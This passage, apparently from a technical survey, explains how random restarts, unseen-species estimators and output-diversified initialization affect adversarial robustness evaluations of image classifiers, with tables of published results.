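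Suppose n restarts have finished and s of them broke a particular image. If the evaluator picks k of the n runs at random, the chance that all k failed on that image is

C(n − s, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b exceeds a. The average of this ratio over all test images is an unbiased estimate of R(k) for any k up to n. If three of ten runs broke an image, for example, its estimated chance of surviving five is 21/252, or 8.3%. The more obvious calculation, 0.7⁵, gives 16.8%. It is biased, and on average makes a model look more robust than it is.

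Ecologists call this kind of calculation rarefaction. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity* describes it as an average over all subsamples of a given size. In *Estimating the Richness of a Population When the Maximum Number of Classes Is Fixed* (2012), Eren, Chao and colleagues apply a closely related formula to types of prehistoric stone tool, and note that it has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator. The advantage of rarefaction for restarts is that the result does not depend on the order of the runs.

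We can estimate how many new images one more restart would break from Q₁, the number of images that exactly one of the n runs broke. Each image has a chance np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ of being broken exactly once, where p is the chance that a single run breaks that image. Q₁/n is therefore an unbiased estimate of the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ over the images, which is the expected gain from run n. This slightly overstates the gain from run n + 1, because the expected gain shrinks with each run.

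In the 1,000-image example, Q₁ averages 26.9 after ten restarts, so the estimate Q₁/10 averages 2.7 images. The true expected gain from the eleventh run is 2.5. An evaluator could instead count the images that first broke in the tenth run. That count also averages 2.7, but its standard deviation is 1.6 images, compared with 0.4 for Q₁/10.

Predictions further ahead are harder. The naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya in the early 1940s, and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a return trip would find. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) reports that Corbet had caught 118 species exactly once and 74 exactly twice. Good and Toulmin improved on Fisher's answer in 1956. With Q₂ for the number of species that appeared twice, Q₃ for three times and so on, they predicted that a further trip r times as long as the first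 would find

rQ₁ − r²Q₂ + r³Q₃ − …

new species. According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), this estimate works well up to a doubling of the sample, r = 1, but can become unstable beyond that.

The formula can be inaccurate for restarts even when r = 1, because its derivation treats the number of times each species is seen as a Poisson variable, which is a good approximation only if p is small. In the 1,000-image example, going from 10 restarts to 20 should break about 17 more images, but the full formula predicts −25 on average. The error comes from the 400 images with p = 0.9. Most runs break these images, so they add large positive and negative terms that don't cancel. Keeping only the first four terms removes nearly all of their effect and gives 17.8.

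*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) extends the Good–Toulmin estimator to samples that contain several species, without assuming that the species in a sample are independent. The bound on its squared error grows with the square of the largest number of species in one sample, so it is of little use when one restart (the sample) breaks hundreds of images (the species). Eriksson also explains that the furthest reliable prediction, as a multiple of the data already collected, grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Predicting further requires an extra assumption, such as a power law.

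An evaluator can estimate a minimum for how much further the curve could fall. Böhme describes the Chao2 estimator, which estimates that at least Q₁²/(2Q₂) species remain undiscovered. With the average values of Q₁ and Q₂ from the example, it gives 31 further breakable images after ten restarts, when the true number is 57. After 100 restarts it gives 14.6, which is correct. By then nearly all the remaining breakable images have the same p, and Böhme notes that the estimator is unbiased when the rarest species are about equally easy to detect.

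Such an estimate can be very uncertain. For one site, Eren and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval of 32 to 340 types of tool edge, although their classification had only 108 possible types. Their corrected interval, which accounts for this maximum, was 31 to 104. A test set also has a fixed size, so the same correction applies.

### When restarts are not independent

The formula (1 − p)ᴷ assumes that each run draws its start independently. This assumption fails if the code mistakenly resets the random seed to the same value before every restart. A deterministic model and attack will then produce the same run K times, so the evaluator has tried only one start.

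Dependence between starts can also help. In the one-dimensional example from the first section, δ runs from −8 to 8 and PGD succeeds from any start to the right of 2, so p = 3/8. Two independent starts both fail with probability (5/8)², or 39%. If the second start is instead −δ, the mirror image of the first, both fail only when δ is between −2 and 2, which has probability 25%. Each start is still uniform on its own, but the pair covers the interval better.

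If an attack learns from earlier runs, p changes as the evaluation proceeds. Böhme studied this problem in AFL, a program that tests software with random inputs and reuses the ones that reached new code. In the first few hours, estimates of the total number of program paths were often much too low because AFL was still getting better at finding them. The effect faded as discoveries became rarer. Estimates from the first few runs of an adaptive attack could overstate a model's robustness for the same reason.

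Evaluators sometimes use the same noise pattern for every image in a restart. This makes the images' results dependent on each other but doesn't change R(K), because the expected value of an average is the same whether or not its terms are independent. It can, however, make the measured accuracy vary more from one evaluation to the next.

### Repeated attempts on randomized models

Repeated attempts on a randomized model can succeed even without a new starting point. If the model answers correctly with probability 0.99 each time, it has a 37% chance of getting the same image right 100 times in a row.

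Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this weakness the "Nag Factor". They tested it on randomized smoothing, a defense that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They also made a deterministic version that used the same noise every time. As the number of attempts rose, the deterministic version's accuracy stayed constant and the randomized version's fell below it, even with 100 noisy copies per vote, the number that the defense's inventors had used.

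Whether one wrong answer should count depends on the threat model. If a spam filter lets senders resubmit the same message, an attacker may need only one mistake. But an evaluation of robust accuracy usually measures whether a change to the image makes the model err in general, and a single error may be luck.

To check whether an attack on a randomized defense succeeded by chance, researchers can save the adversarial example and test it again with new random draws. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) did this in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* for DiffPure, a defense that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. An earlier attack, DiffAttack, had reported a robust accuracy of 46.88% against DiffPure on CIFAR-10. When Du and colleagues retested DiffAttack's examples, accuracy was 55.49% with one new draw per image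 and 61.57% with 50, so the original figure had considerably understated how well the defense withstood that attack.

Averaging over more draws does not always improve the model's accuracy. Du and colleagues also built a stronger attack that computes exact gradients through the whole defense. On its examples, accuracy was 45.69% with one draw and 42.75% with 50. Averaging over many draws reinforces the answer the model gives most often, whether it is right or wrong. It also makes accuracy more stable across trials. In three trials on the same 60 images, accuracy ranged from 48.33% to 58.33% with one draw and from 55.00% to 58.33% with 50.

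A chance error can also make an attack look weaker than it is. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) found that AutoAttack's original code accepted an example as adversarial after a single wrong answer, even in the version meant for randomized models. An example that fooled the model once by chance could therefore replace one that would have fooled it almost every time. This may explain why the randomized version sometimes gave higher accuracy than the standard one. The proposed correction evaluates each candidate 20 times and keeps the one on which the model is least accurate.

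The number of draws in the recheck should increase with the number of candidates. Suppose 20 restarts each produce a candidate that fools the model on 20% of draws. If the evaluator tests each candidate on five new draws and counts a majority of errors as success, the probability that at least one passes by chance is about 70%. With 51 draws each, that probability is below one in 10,000.

Another option is to fix the model's random seed, so that the same image always gets the same answer and p again depends only on the start. Lucas and colleagues found that this made little difference to the measured robustness of randomized smoothing or of a second defense. For DiffPure, however, accuracy under the same attack fell from 88% to 67%. When the model alternated between two fixed noise patterns, accuracy was 83%. Fixing the seed makes restarts easier to interpret, but the model tested is then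 somewhat different from the one its designers intended to use.

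## What experiments with many restarts have found

In their 2017 paper, Mądry and colleagues took five test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD on every image from 100,000 random points in its perturbation ball, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

For any one image, the final losses were close together, with none far above the rest. They were much lower on the adversarially trained networks than on the ordinary ones. The runs had reached many separate maxima, as described in the first section.

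Mądry and colleagues inferred that PGD is close to the best possible first-order attack, one that uses only the loss and its gradient. If a ball contains very many maxima of similar height, any other method that follows the gradient should end at a similar height. A network that withstands PGD should therefore withstand those methods too. They acknowledged that much higher maxima might exist in isolated places, but thought first-order methods would have trouble finding them.

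The data don't fully support this inference. If PGD fails on an image from all 100,000 random starts, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.00003 on the chance that a single restart succeeds. That bound applies only to PGD from uniform random starts, and another first-order attack may have a much better chance on the same image.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals*, found images for which this is true. Their attack computes guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs over a small box around the current point, and moves along the slope of those bounds. If the bounds are 2x and 2x + 3, for example, the slope is 2. This slope reflects the whole box, unlike an ordinary gradient, which describes a single point. The attack enlarges the box until the bounds no longer rule out an error or the box reaches a size limit.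 After a number of such moves, the attack switches to ordinary PGD.

On two images, PGD failed from all 100,000 random starts, and its final losses were as concentrated as in the 2017 experiment. With the interval moves added, the same number of starts produced more than 50,000 adversarial examples. The chance of success per start therefore rose from below 0.00003 to about half. Wang and colleagues had picked images on which they knew PGD failed and their own attack succeeded, so these two cases don't show how common such failures are.

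Their results on 1,024 MNIST images are more informative about that. On two adversarially trained networks, PGD succeeded on 39.2% and 34.4% of the images, and the interval attack on 56.2% and 44.4%. Both attacks ran for the same time, enough for PGD to take about 7,200 steps on the first network and 42,000 on the second, equivalent to 180 and 1,050 runs of 40 steps. On a third network, which Mądry and colleagues had trained, PGD succeeded on 7.2% of the images and the interval attack on 11.6%.

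### The public challenges

That third network came from a public challenge. Mądry and colleagues released an MNIST network and a CIFAR-10 network for others to attack and kept leaderboards of the results. The table shows some later attacks, mostly from Tashiro and colleagues. MultiTargeted is a version of PGD that tries to raise the logit of a different wrong class in each restart.

| Network | Attack | Steps per run | Restarts | Robust accuracy |
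|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| MNIST | PGD, tuned | 1,000 | 1,800 | 88.21% |
| MNIST | MultiTargeted | 1,000 | 1,800 | 88.36% |
| MNIST | PGD from output-diversified starts, tuned | 1,000 | 1,000 | 88.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 20 | 20 | 46.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD from output-diversified starts | 20 | 20 | 44.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, tuned | 1,000 | 180 | 44.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | MultiTargeted | 1,000 | 180 | 44.03% |
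| CIFAR-10 | PGD from output-diversified starts, tuned | 150 | 20 | 44.00% |

On MNIST, most of the improvement came from more computation. Twenty restarts of ordinary PGD reduced the model's accuracy to 90.31%, nearly three points lower than the single run did, and the tuned attack reduced it by another two points. With that much computation, changing the loss or the starting points changed the result by no more than 0.15 points.

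On CIFAR-10, better starting points lowered accuracy about as much as a large increase in computation did. Tuned PGD used 180,000 steps per image instead of 400 and lowered accuracy by 1.55 points. Output-diversified starts lowered it by 1.61 points with no extra steps. The new loss in MultiTargeted lowered it 0.48 points more than tuned PGD did, with the same amount of computation. Tuned PGD used longer runs as well as more restarts, so we can't determine from these results how much the restarts alone contributed.

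The choice of loss also affects the results of single runs. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019) lists the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy as 45.84% under 20-step PGD on the cross-entropy and 46.90% on a margin loss. This gap of about one percentage point is larger than those among the three strongest attacks in the table.

These results support Mądry and colleagues in practice, even though the interval attack contradicts their general claim. On both challenge networks, three quite different attacks ended within about half a point of each other and roughly two points below 20 restarts of plain PGD. This agreement is better evidence than a flat curve from any one attack, although all three use gradients and could miss the same adversarial examples.

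### Defenses that distort the loss

Restarts gave much more misleading results for defenses that act on the logits. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty to adversarial training that pushes the logits of an image and its adversarial version toward each other. They also proposed two methods that need less computation and no adversarial examples during training. Clean logit pairing, described in the first section, applies the penalty to pairs of clean images, and logit squeezing penalizes large logits.

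On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing raised accuracy under targeted attack from 3.9% to 27.9%. On MNIST, they reported accuracy under attack of 96.4% with adversarial logit pairing, 93.2% with adversarial training alone and 86.4% with logit squeezing. The MNIST attack was a single run of 40 steps. The ImageNet attacks took at most ten steps of 2/255 within a ball of radius 16/255. Even if the gradient for each pixel never changes sign, ten such steps bring only 62.5% of pixels that start at uniformly random positions to the edge of the ball.

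Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran the attack for longer and reduced the ImageNet accuracy to 0.6% under the same threat model. Mosbach and colleagues tested clean logit pairing, logit squeezing and adversarial logit pairing with more steps and many random restarts. They concluded that the first two only made the search harder, without providing real robustness, and that adversarial logit pairing might help, but much less than its inventors had reported.

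Shafahi and colleagues published a restart curve for a CIFAR-10 model defended by training with logit squeezing and noisy images. They also tried longer runs on a margin loss.

| Loss | Runs | Steps per run | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 20 | 52.3% |
| Cross-entropy | 3 | 20 | 50.43% |
| Cross-entropy | 5 | 20 | 50.21% |
| Cross-entropy | 8 | 20 | 49.86% |
| Cross-entropy | 9 | 20 | 49.86% |
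| Margin | 1 | 20 | 49.73% |
| Margin | 1 | 40 | 45.33% |
| Margin | 1 | 100 | 42.36% |
| Margin | 1 | 1,000 | 40.94% |

They described the accuracy as having reached a plateau at nine restarts. The restart results alone are weak evidence for this, since the eighth run lowered accuracy by 0.18 points, almost as much as the fifth, sixth and seventh combined. The longer runs are stronger evidence against a plateau. One run of 100 steps on the margin loss took fewer steps than nine short restarts and left accuracy 7.5 points lower. Changing the loss lowered accuracy by 2.6 points at 20 steps, and lengthening the run to 100 steps lowered it by another 7.4.

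The longer attack also reversed the comparison with adversarial training. Under one 20-step run, the squeezed model looked 6.5 points more robust than the CIFAR-10 challenge network. After 1,000 steps, its accuracy was about three points below the challenge network's 44.00% under the strongest attack in the earlier table.

### Why so few starts succeed

Label smoothing can cause an even larger error. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation. Ordinary training sets the target probability of the correct class to 1. With ten classes and a smoothing factor of 0.9, label smoothing lowers that target to 0.19 and raises the target for each other class to 0.09. The training loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by ln(0.19/0.09), or about 0.75, so a larger gap increases the loss, as a smaller one does.

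Smoothing compresses the logits into a narrow range. In the experiments of Fu and colleagues, they ranged from about −5 to 15 without smoothing and from −0.08 to 0.7 with it. The logit of the correct class can still fall as the image changes, but it may reach its lowest point before any other logit overtakes it. In their one-dimensional illustration, an attack that follows the falling logit ends in a part of the ball where the model makes no errors.

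An experiment with two starting points supports this account. It used Carlini and Wagner's attack, which minimizes a combination of the size of the change and a margin loss, so it can start outside the perturbation ball. The smoothed CIFAR-10 model had 37.83% accuracy when the attack started from the original image, but only 8.49% when it started from a completely black image. For a network trained with Mądry's method, accuracy was 43.14% and 42.12%, respectively.

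A distorted loss makes p small because most of the ball then lies on slopes that lead to harmless maxima. In the one-dimensional example from the first section, three-eighths of the interval led to the higher peak. Suppose an attack must find the higher peak along each of five such independent directions. Then p is (3/8)⁵, or 0.0074, and the attack needs 403 restarts for a 95% chance of success. With ten directions, it needs about 54,000. Adversarial examples are still as common along each direction as before, but an ordinary restart experiment would almost certainly miss them.

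### Adversarial examples that PGD misses

Exact verification shows more directly when PGD misses an adversarial example, because it finds one whenever one exists. Tjeng and colleagues used it on small networks to compute each image's minimum adversarial distortion, the smallest ε at which the image has an adversarial example. PGD nearly always succeeded when this distortion was small compared with the radius of the ball it searched, but its success rate fell sharply as the distortion approached the radius. For images with the same minimum distortion, PGD also tended to do worse on networks trained to withstand larger changes.

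A simple case shows why distance matters. Suppose the margin depends linearly on the pixels, every pixel has equal influence, and the attack moves each one up or down by ε. The attack then needs 75% of the pixels to move in the right direction if the minimum adversarial distortion is half of ε, and 97.5% if it is 95% of ε. On a linear model the gradient gives every direction correctly, but on a curved loss surface a few wrong directions may be enough to make the run fail.

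Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network so that as many adversarial examples as possible lie just inside the edge of the ball. The network would look robust to PGD but still be vulnerable, and exact verification would reveal the vulnerability.

*Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) describes a method that looks for inputs on which separately trained networks disagree, then discards the networks that disagree most with the others. The method was designed to find these inputs with exact verification. When gradient attacks replaced verification on small reinforcement-learning networks, they sometimes underestimated the disagreement, and the method kept poor networks that verification had removed.

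Exact verification is too slow for larger networks, but a different kind of attack can reveal part of the gap. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, developed one for ReLU networks that does not use gradient descent. It gave robust accuracies similar to or significantly lower than those from PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (2024) reports that adversarial training cut PGD's success rate on an MNIST network from 96.78% to 4.92%. Although the PGD runs were long enough to converge, a method that takes account of the network's ReLU activations did significantly better on the robust models.

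### What a flat restart curve means

Researchers often take it as a sign that an evaluation is reliable when more restarts barely lower accuracy. For example, *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that 1,000 random restarts lowered accuracy only marginally, and cites this as part of its evidence that gradient masking is absent. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* makes a similar argument.

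If the curve is flat, with few new images breaking between restart K and restart 2K, then few of the surviving images can have a p (the chance that a single restart succeeds) of around 1/K. An evaluator who repeats the same attack a few more times should therefore expect little change. But the curve looks the same whether p is zero because an image has no adversarial examples or close to zero because this attack almost never finds them.

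Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that PGD with a fixed step size often returns to a point it has already visited. On a deterministic model it then repeats the same loop forever, so the run can safely stop. In one experiment they used the saved steps to restart from a new random point, with a total of 500 steps per image.

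They tried this on seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that measures robustness with a suite of attacks. On four of them, an unsuccessful run entered a loop after 35 to 44 steps on average, which left time for roughly 11 to 14 runs per image. The additional runs lowered robust accuracy by 0.25 to 0.34 points. On the other three, restarts changed robust accuracy by at most 0.10 points. However, many runs on these models took hundreds of steps to enter a loop or never did, so few images got more than one or two runs.

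Under the usual interpretation, PGD had nearly converged on the first four models. However, Doldo and colleagues also compared PGD of up to 1,000 steps with the leaderboard's own figures. The results differed by up to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 points on CIFAR-100, which could be many times more than the restarts gained. On ImageNet, the difference was within 1 point for four of their five models. PGD may therefore be a better guide for some datasets than for others, and we could not tell which from the restart results alone.

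Each of these comparisons covers only two settings, without the intermediate points of a full curve, and the more detailed curve from Shafahi and colleagues is now seven years old. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) used three random starts per image to compare standard image models with versions that use differential attention, a modified way of weighting parts of the input. The restarts made the attack more successful on both kinds of model but did not change which kind was more vulnerable. A few restarts can therefore be enough to compare two similar models, even if the measured robustness of both is too high.

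An evaluator has to change something other than the random start to find out why a curve is flat. Fu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show how differently two models can respond to such a change. Each number is the model's accuracy after the attack.

| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| MultiTargeted, 18 restarts | 25.02% | 50.34% |
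| Auto-PGD, 100 steps | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| Output-diversified starts, 20 restarts | 0.15% | 49.13% |
| PGD examples made for an ordinary model | 8.15% | 85.15% |

The adversarially trained network lost about two points of accuracy when the loss, the step size or the starting points changed, while the smoothed model lost nearly all its accuracy. The smoothed model also showed two of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. A single step broke more images than 20 steps did, and examples made for another network, without access to the smoothed model's gradients, worked far better than a direct attack. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of masking in adversarial training itself, and their attacks on it succeeded at a rate consistent with the one Mądry and colleagues had reported.

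Carlini and colleagues recommend checks that separate the possible causes:

- **Runs that are too short.** Doubling the number of steps should not make the attack more successful. A hundred to a thousand steps are generally enough for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at ε = 8/255, but some models have needed a million.
- **Useless gradients.** Attacks that don't use gradients, and examples transferred from a similar undefended model, should succeed less often than PGD. The evaluator should compare them image by image, because an average can hide images that only the weaker attack breaks.
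- **A search that misses obvious errors.** A few hundred thousand random points around each of about a hundred images should reveal no adversarial examples that PGD missed.
- **A broken attack.** With no limit on the size of the change, accuracy should fall to zero.

They also suggest trying random starts at least once, and note that earlier work found ten or more to be effective.

The last check on the list is the easiest to pass. Shafahi and colleagues confirmed that an unbounded attack reduced their squeezed model's accuracy to 0%, and took this as evidence against masking. But longer attack runs within the original perturbation ball lowered its accuracy by almost nine points.

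PGD can overstate a model's robustness even when the defense passes every check. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) tested its own defense for all five of Athalye's warning signs. Accuracy was 76.81% after one step and 44.83% after 40, so the iterative attack was stronger. Accuracy was 70.13% on transferred examples and 0% under an unbounded attack, and it fell steadily as the perturbation ball grew. Sampling 100,000 random points in the ball found no errors on the images that PGD had failed to break. AutoAttack nevertheless reduced accuracy to 39.43%, so 40-step PGD had overstated the model's robustness by at least 5.4 points.

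## Output-diversified initialization

Uniform noise produces starting points that are far apart as images, but the model gives nearly the same logits for all of them. To vary the logits too, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) proposed output-diversified initialization (ODI) in *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks*, which they later expanded into *Diversity Can Be Transferred*. ODI moves the image so that its logits shift in a random direction, and an ordinary attack such as PGD then starts from the result.

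### The algorithm

Let g_c(x) be the logit of class c for an image x, in a model with C classes. Each restart with ODI goes as follows:

1. Draw an image x₀ uniformly from the perturbation ball.
2. Draw a weight for each class, w₁ to w_C, uniformly between −1 and 1.
3. Take N gradient steps that increase the weighted sum of the logits, S(x) = w₁g₁(x) + … + w_C g_C(x).
4. Run the ordinary attack from the resulting image, x_N.

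Under an ℓ∞ limit, each gradient step is

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + η · sign(∇S(xₖ)) ),

where η is the step size and Π is the same projection as in PGD. An ℓ2 attack divides the gradient by its length instead of taking its signs. The weights stay fixed during a restart, and the next restart draws new ones. A step costs one forward and one backward pass through the network, like a step of PGD.

Tashiro and colleagues normally used two steps of size ε, which together can move a pixel by 2ε, the full width of the ball. If the signs of the gradient were the same everywhere in the ball, every pixel would end at an edge regardless of x₀, and the resulting starting point would depend only on the class weights. In a real network the signs vary within the ball, so x₀ also has some influence.

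The first three stages do not use the correct label, so a black-box attacker can compute the same kind of direction with a surrogate model, even one trained on different classes.

### A linear example

Suppose a model has four inputs and three logits, and each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs. The weights are (1, −1, 0, 2) for the first logit, (0, 1, 1, −1) for the second and (−1, 0, 1, 0) for the third. Each input may change by at most ε = 0.1.

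If ODI draws the class weights (0.5, −1, 0.2), the gradient of the weighted sum is

0.5 × (1, −1, 0, 2) − 1 × (0, 1, 1, −1) + 0.2 × (−1, 0, 1, 0) = (0.3, −1.5, −0.8, 2).

ODI therefore raises the first and fourth inputs by 0.1 and lowers the other two by 0.1. This shifts the logits by (0.4, −0.3, −0.2). The third logit falls although its class weight is positive, because ODI maximizes only the weighted sum. If the class weights are instead (−1, 0.5, 0.5), the gradient is (−1.5, 1.5, 1, −2.5). Each entry has the opposite sign to the same entry in the first gradient, so the logits shift by the opposite amounts, (−0.4, 0.3, 0.2).

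No allowed change can shift the first logit by more than 0.4. Uniform noise shifts it with a standard deviation of 0.14, and by 0.3 or more in either direction about 2% of the time. In an image with thousands of pixel values, random changes cancel much more completely, so noise typically produces a far smaller fraction of the largest possible shift.

The box of allowed changes has 16 corners, and ODI can reach 14 of them. No choice of class weights leads to (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) or its opposite. These two corners change the output least, since they move the second logit by 0.1 and leave the others unchanged.

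### How different the starts are

Tashiro and colleagues compared the two kinds of start on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8/255. For each of 100 test images, they drew ten starts of each kind and ran 20 steps of PGD from each. The table gives averages over pairs of runs on the same image.

| Measure | Uniform starts | ODI starts | After PGD from uniform starts | After PGD from ODI starts |
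|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 distance between images | 1.42 | 2.18 | 1.15 | 1.30 |
| Distance between logits | 0.38 | 6.41 | 0.57 | 1.09 |
| Cosine similarity of loss gradients | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The gradients at two uniform starts point in almost the same direction, so PGD tends to move the same way at first from both. ODI starts differ more in their gradients as well as their logits, but PGD removes most of this extra difference in the logits. The logits from ODI starts are 17 times as far apart as those from uniform starts before the attack, and less than twice as far apart after it.

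A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Tashiro and colleagues objected that noise was too weak a baseline, because ODI takes two optimization steps and noise takes none. The reviewer asked how diverse the outputs would be after two steps of ordinary PGD. The distance between logits was 0.43, barely more than for noise. PGD increases the same loss from every start, so it moves the logits in much the same way each time. ODI's diversity must therefore come from its random class weights.

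### Robust accuracy compared with uniform starts

In their first experiments, Tashiro and colleagues ran each attack with 20 restarts on four networks. They attacked all the test images for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the first 1,000 for ImageNet. The untargeted attacks maximized the margin loss, and the targeted ones used cross-entropy.

| Network | PGD steps per run | Robust accuracy, uniform starts | Robust accuracy, ODI | Targeted success, uniform starts | Targeted success, ODI |
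|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 40 | 90.31% | 90.06% | 1.63% | 1.66% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 20 | 46.03% | 44.32% | 23.67% | 23.87% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 50 | 55.9% | 53.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 50 | 43.3% | 42.3% | 30.9% | 36.5% |

The radii were 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. For the adversarially trained ImageNet network, they were 4/255 in the untargeted attack and 16/255 in the targeted one. The radius for the ordinary ImageNet network was much smaller, 0.0005 or 0.002, because otherwise both attacks might have succeeded on every image.

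ODI helped most in the targeted attack on the adversarially trained ImageNet network. Tashiro and colleagues suggest that diverse outputs matter more when there are 1,000 classes. They attribute the small gain on MNIST to the network there being closer to linear. A reviewer called this explanation too vague because Tashiro and colleagues had not defined or measured nonlinearity.

They also tested six published defenses on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, using 20-step runs. UAT and RST add unlabeled images to adversarial training, while YOPO and free adversarial training reduce the computation it needs.

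| Defense | Uniform start, one run | Uniform starts, 20 restarts | ODI, 20 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAT | 62.63% | 61.93% | 57.43% |
| RST | 61.17% | 60.77% | 59.93% |
| Feature scattering | 59.69% | 56.49% | 39.52% |
| Metric learning | 50.57% | 49.91% | 47.64% |
| YOPO | 47.70% | 47.07% | 45.09% |
| Free adversarial training | 47.19% | 46.39% | 44.20% |

Twenty uniform restarts left the defenses in the same order as a single run, but with ODI, UAT fell behind RST and feature scattering dropped from third place to last. Someone choosing between these defenses based on uniform restarts could have picked the wrong one.

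Random variation is too small to explain most of these differences. When Tashiro and colleagues repeated the full 20-restart ODI attack five times on the network from the diversity experiment, the highest and lowest accuracies differed by about 0.1 points.

In the same experiment they varied the number of ODI steps from 2 to 16 and the step size from ε/8 to ε. Average robust accuracy stayed between 44.42% and 44.47%, so sixteen ODI steps, almost as many as in the PGD run itself, were no more useful than two. All the settings allowed a total movement of at least 2ε, so the experiment does not show how well an initialization with less movement would work.

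One MNIST attack used a different setting, 50 steps of 0.05, because a single step of 0.3 was considered too coarse for such a large ball.

### Equal compute

ODI had an advantage in these first comparisons because it took two steps in addition to those of PGD. On CIFAR-10, each ODI run took 22 steps, 10% more than the baseline's 20. Tashiro and colleagues' public code creates the uniform baseline the same way, by setting the number of ODI steps to zero. Another NeurIPS reviewer suspected that the gain might disappear if both attacks took the same number of steps.

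The expanded paper counts the two ODI steps toward the total of 20, which leaves 18 for PGD. With this count, ODI's gain on CIFAR-10 was 1.61 points, the figure given in the previous section, instead of 1.71. On MNIST the gain shrank from 0.25 points to 0.10, with a reported variation of 0.05 points over three trials. ODI's result on the adversarially trained ImageNet network was still 42.3%.

The extra steps could instead go toward more restarts of uniform PGD. Twenty ODI restarts of 22 steps take as many steps as 22 uniform restarts of 20. The expected gain from a restart never grows, so the two additional uniform restarts should on average gain no more than the earlier ones did. For five of the six defenses, the 19 restarts after the first lowered accuracy by 0.40 to 0.80 points in total, so two more should lower it by less than 0.1. For feature scattering, they might lower it by about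 0.3. ODI gained at least 0.84 points on every defense, and 17 on feature scattering.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) provide stronger evidence from an independent test in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*. They attacked 35 CIFAR-10 models and 12 CIFAR-100 models with four restarts of 25 steps, plus two steps per restart for ODI. ODI gave a lower robust accuracy than uniform starts on all 47 models, with a median difference of 0.9 points. The difference was at most about two points on 42 of the models and ranged from 5 to 33 points on the other five.

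On four of the CIFAR-10 models, Liu and colleagues also ran longer attacks, with five restarts of 100 steps. ODI took ten steps per restart in these runs.

| Defense | Uniform starts, 100 PGD steps | Uniform starts, 500 PGD steps | ODI, 100 PGD steps | ODI, 500 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLPE | 60.78% | 60.65% | 59.88% | 59.74% |
| Self-adaptive training | 54.39% | 54.29% | 53.62% | 53.49% |
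| OAAT | 51.69% | 51.50% | 51.28% | 51.13% |
| Feature scattering | 54.63% | 52.98% | 42.91% | 38.56% |

On all of these models, the short attack from ODI starts was stronger than the long attack from uniform starts, with little more than a fifth of the steps. On the first three models, using five times as many steps lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 points with either kind of start. An evaluator who saw only the uniform results would therefore have reason to think that PGD had converged, but their accuracy estimate would still be 0.4 to 0.9 points higher than the one found with ODI.

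ODI also came close to matching AutoAttack with much less computation. It was within one point on 43 of the 47 models, and slightly stronger on two. On the most robust CIFAR-10 model, AutoAttack used about 1,290 backward passes per test image, while PGD with ODI used at most 108.

### Random directions and target classes

Part of ODI's benefit comes from leading different restarts toward different wrong classes. The MultiTargeted attack does this by design, aiming each restart at a different class. Its loss is the logit of the target class minus that of the correct class, which is ODI's weighted sum with a weight of 1 for the target, −1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

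To compare the two ideas, Tashiro and colleagues used the MultiTargeted loss to choose starting points and then ran ordinary PGD. This worked slightly better than random class weights, with robust accuracy of 89.95% instead of 90.21% on MNIST, 44.33% instead of 44.45% on CIFAR-10 and 42.2% instead of 42.3% on ImageNet. They think this is because the MultiTargeted steps already serve as the beginning of an attack. Random weights were clearly better on ImageNet for an attack that looks for the smallest adversarial change, where those early steps help less.

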